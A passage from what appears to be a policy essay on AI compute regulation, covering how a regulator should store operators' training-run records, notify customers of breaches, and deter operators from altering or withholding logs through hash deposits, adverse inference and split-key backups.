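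CISA also couldn't contact the people whose details it held, because it had never collected their addresses. It asked the companies to notify them instead. A compute regulator that knew customers only by a code would have the same problem, so whoever keeps the key to the codes should also keep a current contact for each customer. The bank agencies' promise covers only the banks, but a customer needs to hear about a breach directly, since it may want to change a release date or warn an employee named in the records.

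The model clause could cover storage in one further part:

> (i) The regulator shall read an operator's raw records on the operator's premises or systems, and may copy them only after finding in writing that it needs the copy. It shall delete each copy when the matter ends. Within 72 hours of having reason to believe that someone has gained unauthorized access to a system that holds protected records, the regulator shall notify every operator and customer with records in that system.

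The time limit for warning customers starts before the regulator knows exactly what the thief took. Some customers will get a warning that turns out not to concern them, but the regulator can follow up once it knows more. Operators should have the same duty to their customers.

### If the operator alters or withholds its records

The main objection to leaving records with operators is that the company under scrutiny then controls the evidence. It could rewrite a log before an inspector arrives, or claim to have lost it. Withholding is also a realistic worry, since SIFMA reports that some financial firms decline to hand over certain files altogether, even though their regulators have far more power over them than a new compute regulator would have over operators.

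Daily hash deposits would expose any later change to a log. They wouldn't stop an operator from writing a false log, but a central store wouldn't either, because the operator would send it the false log. Either way, the regulator has to cross-check the log against invoices and power readings.

Withholding is harder to deal with, since a hash can't restore a missing file. But the hash does show that the file existed, so the operator can't claim that it never kept one. The law can then ensure that losing a record never helps the operator or its customer. If the utilization records of the 40,000-chip run disappeared, for example, the regulator could assume that the chips ran at full speed. The total would be 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, well over the reporting threshold, and the customer would have a strong reason to choose an operator that looks after its logs. Destroying records to obstruct a federal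 investigation is already a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

None of this helps if the operator goes bankrupt, loses its logs to ransomware, or keeps them in a country whose government won't admit inspectors. For the largest runs, the law should therefore require the logs to be backed up in a split-key store during training. The same store would suit the sealed copies that a regulator might demand from developers with their own data centers.
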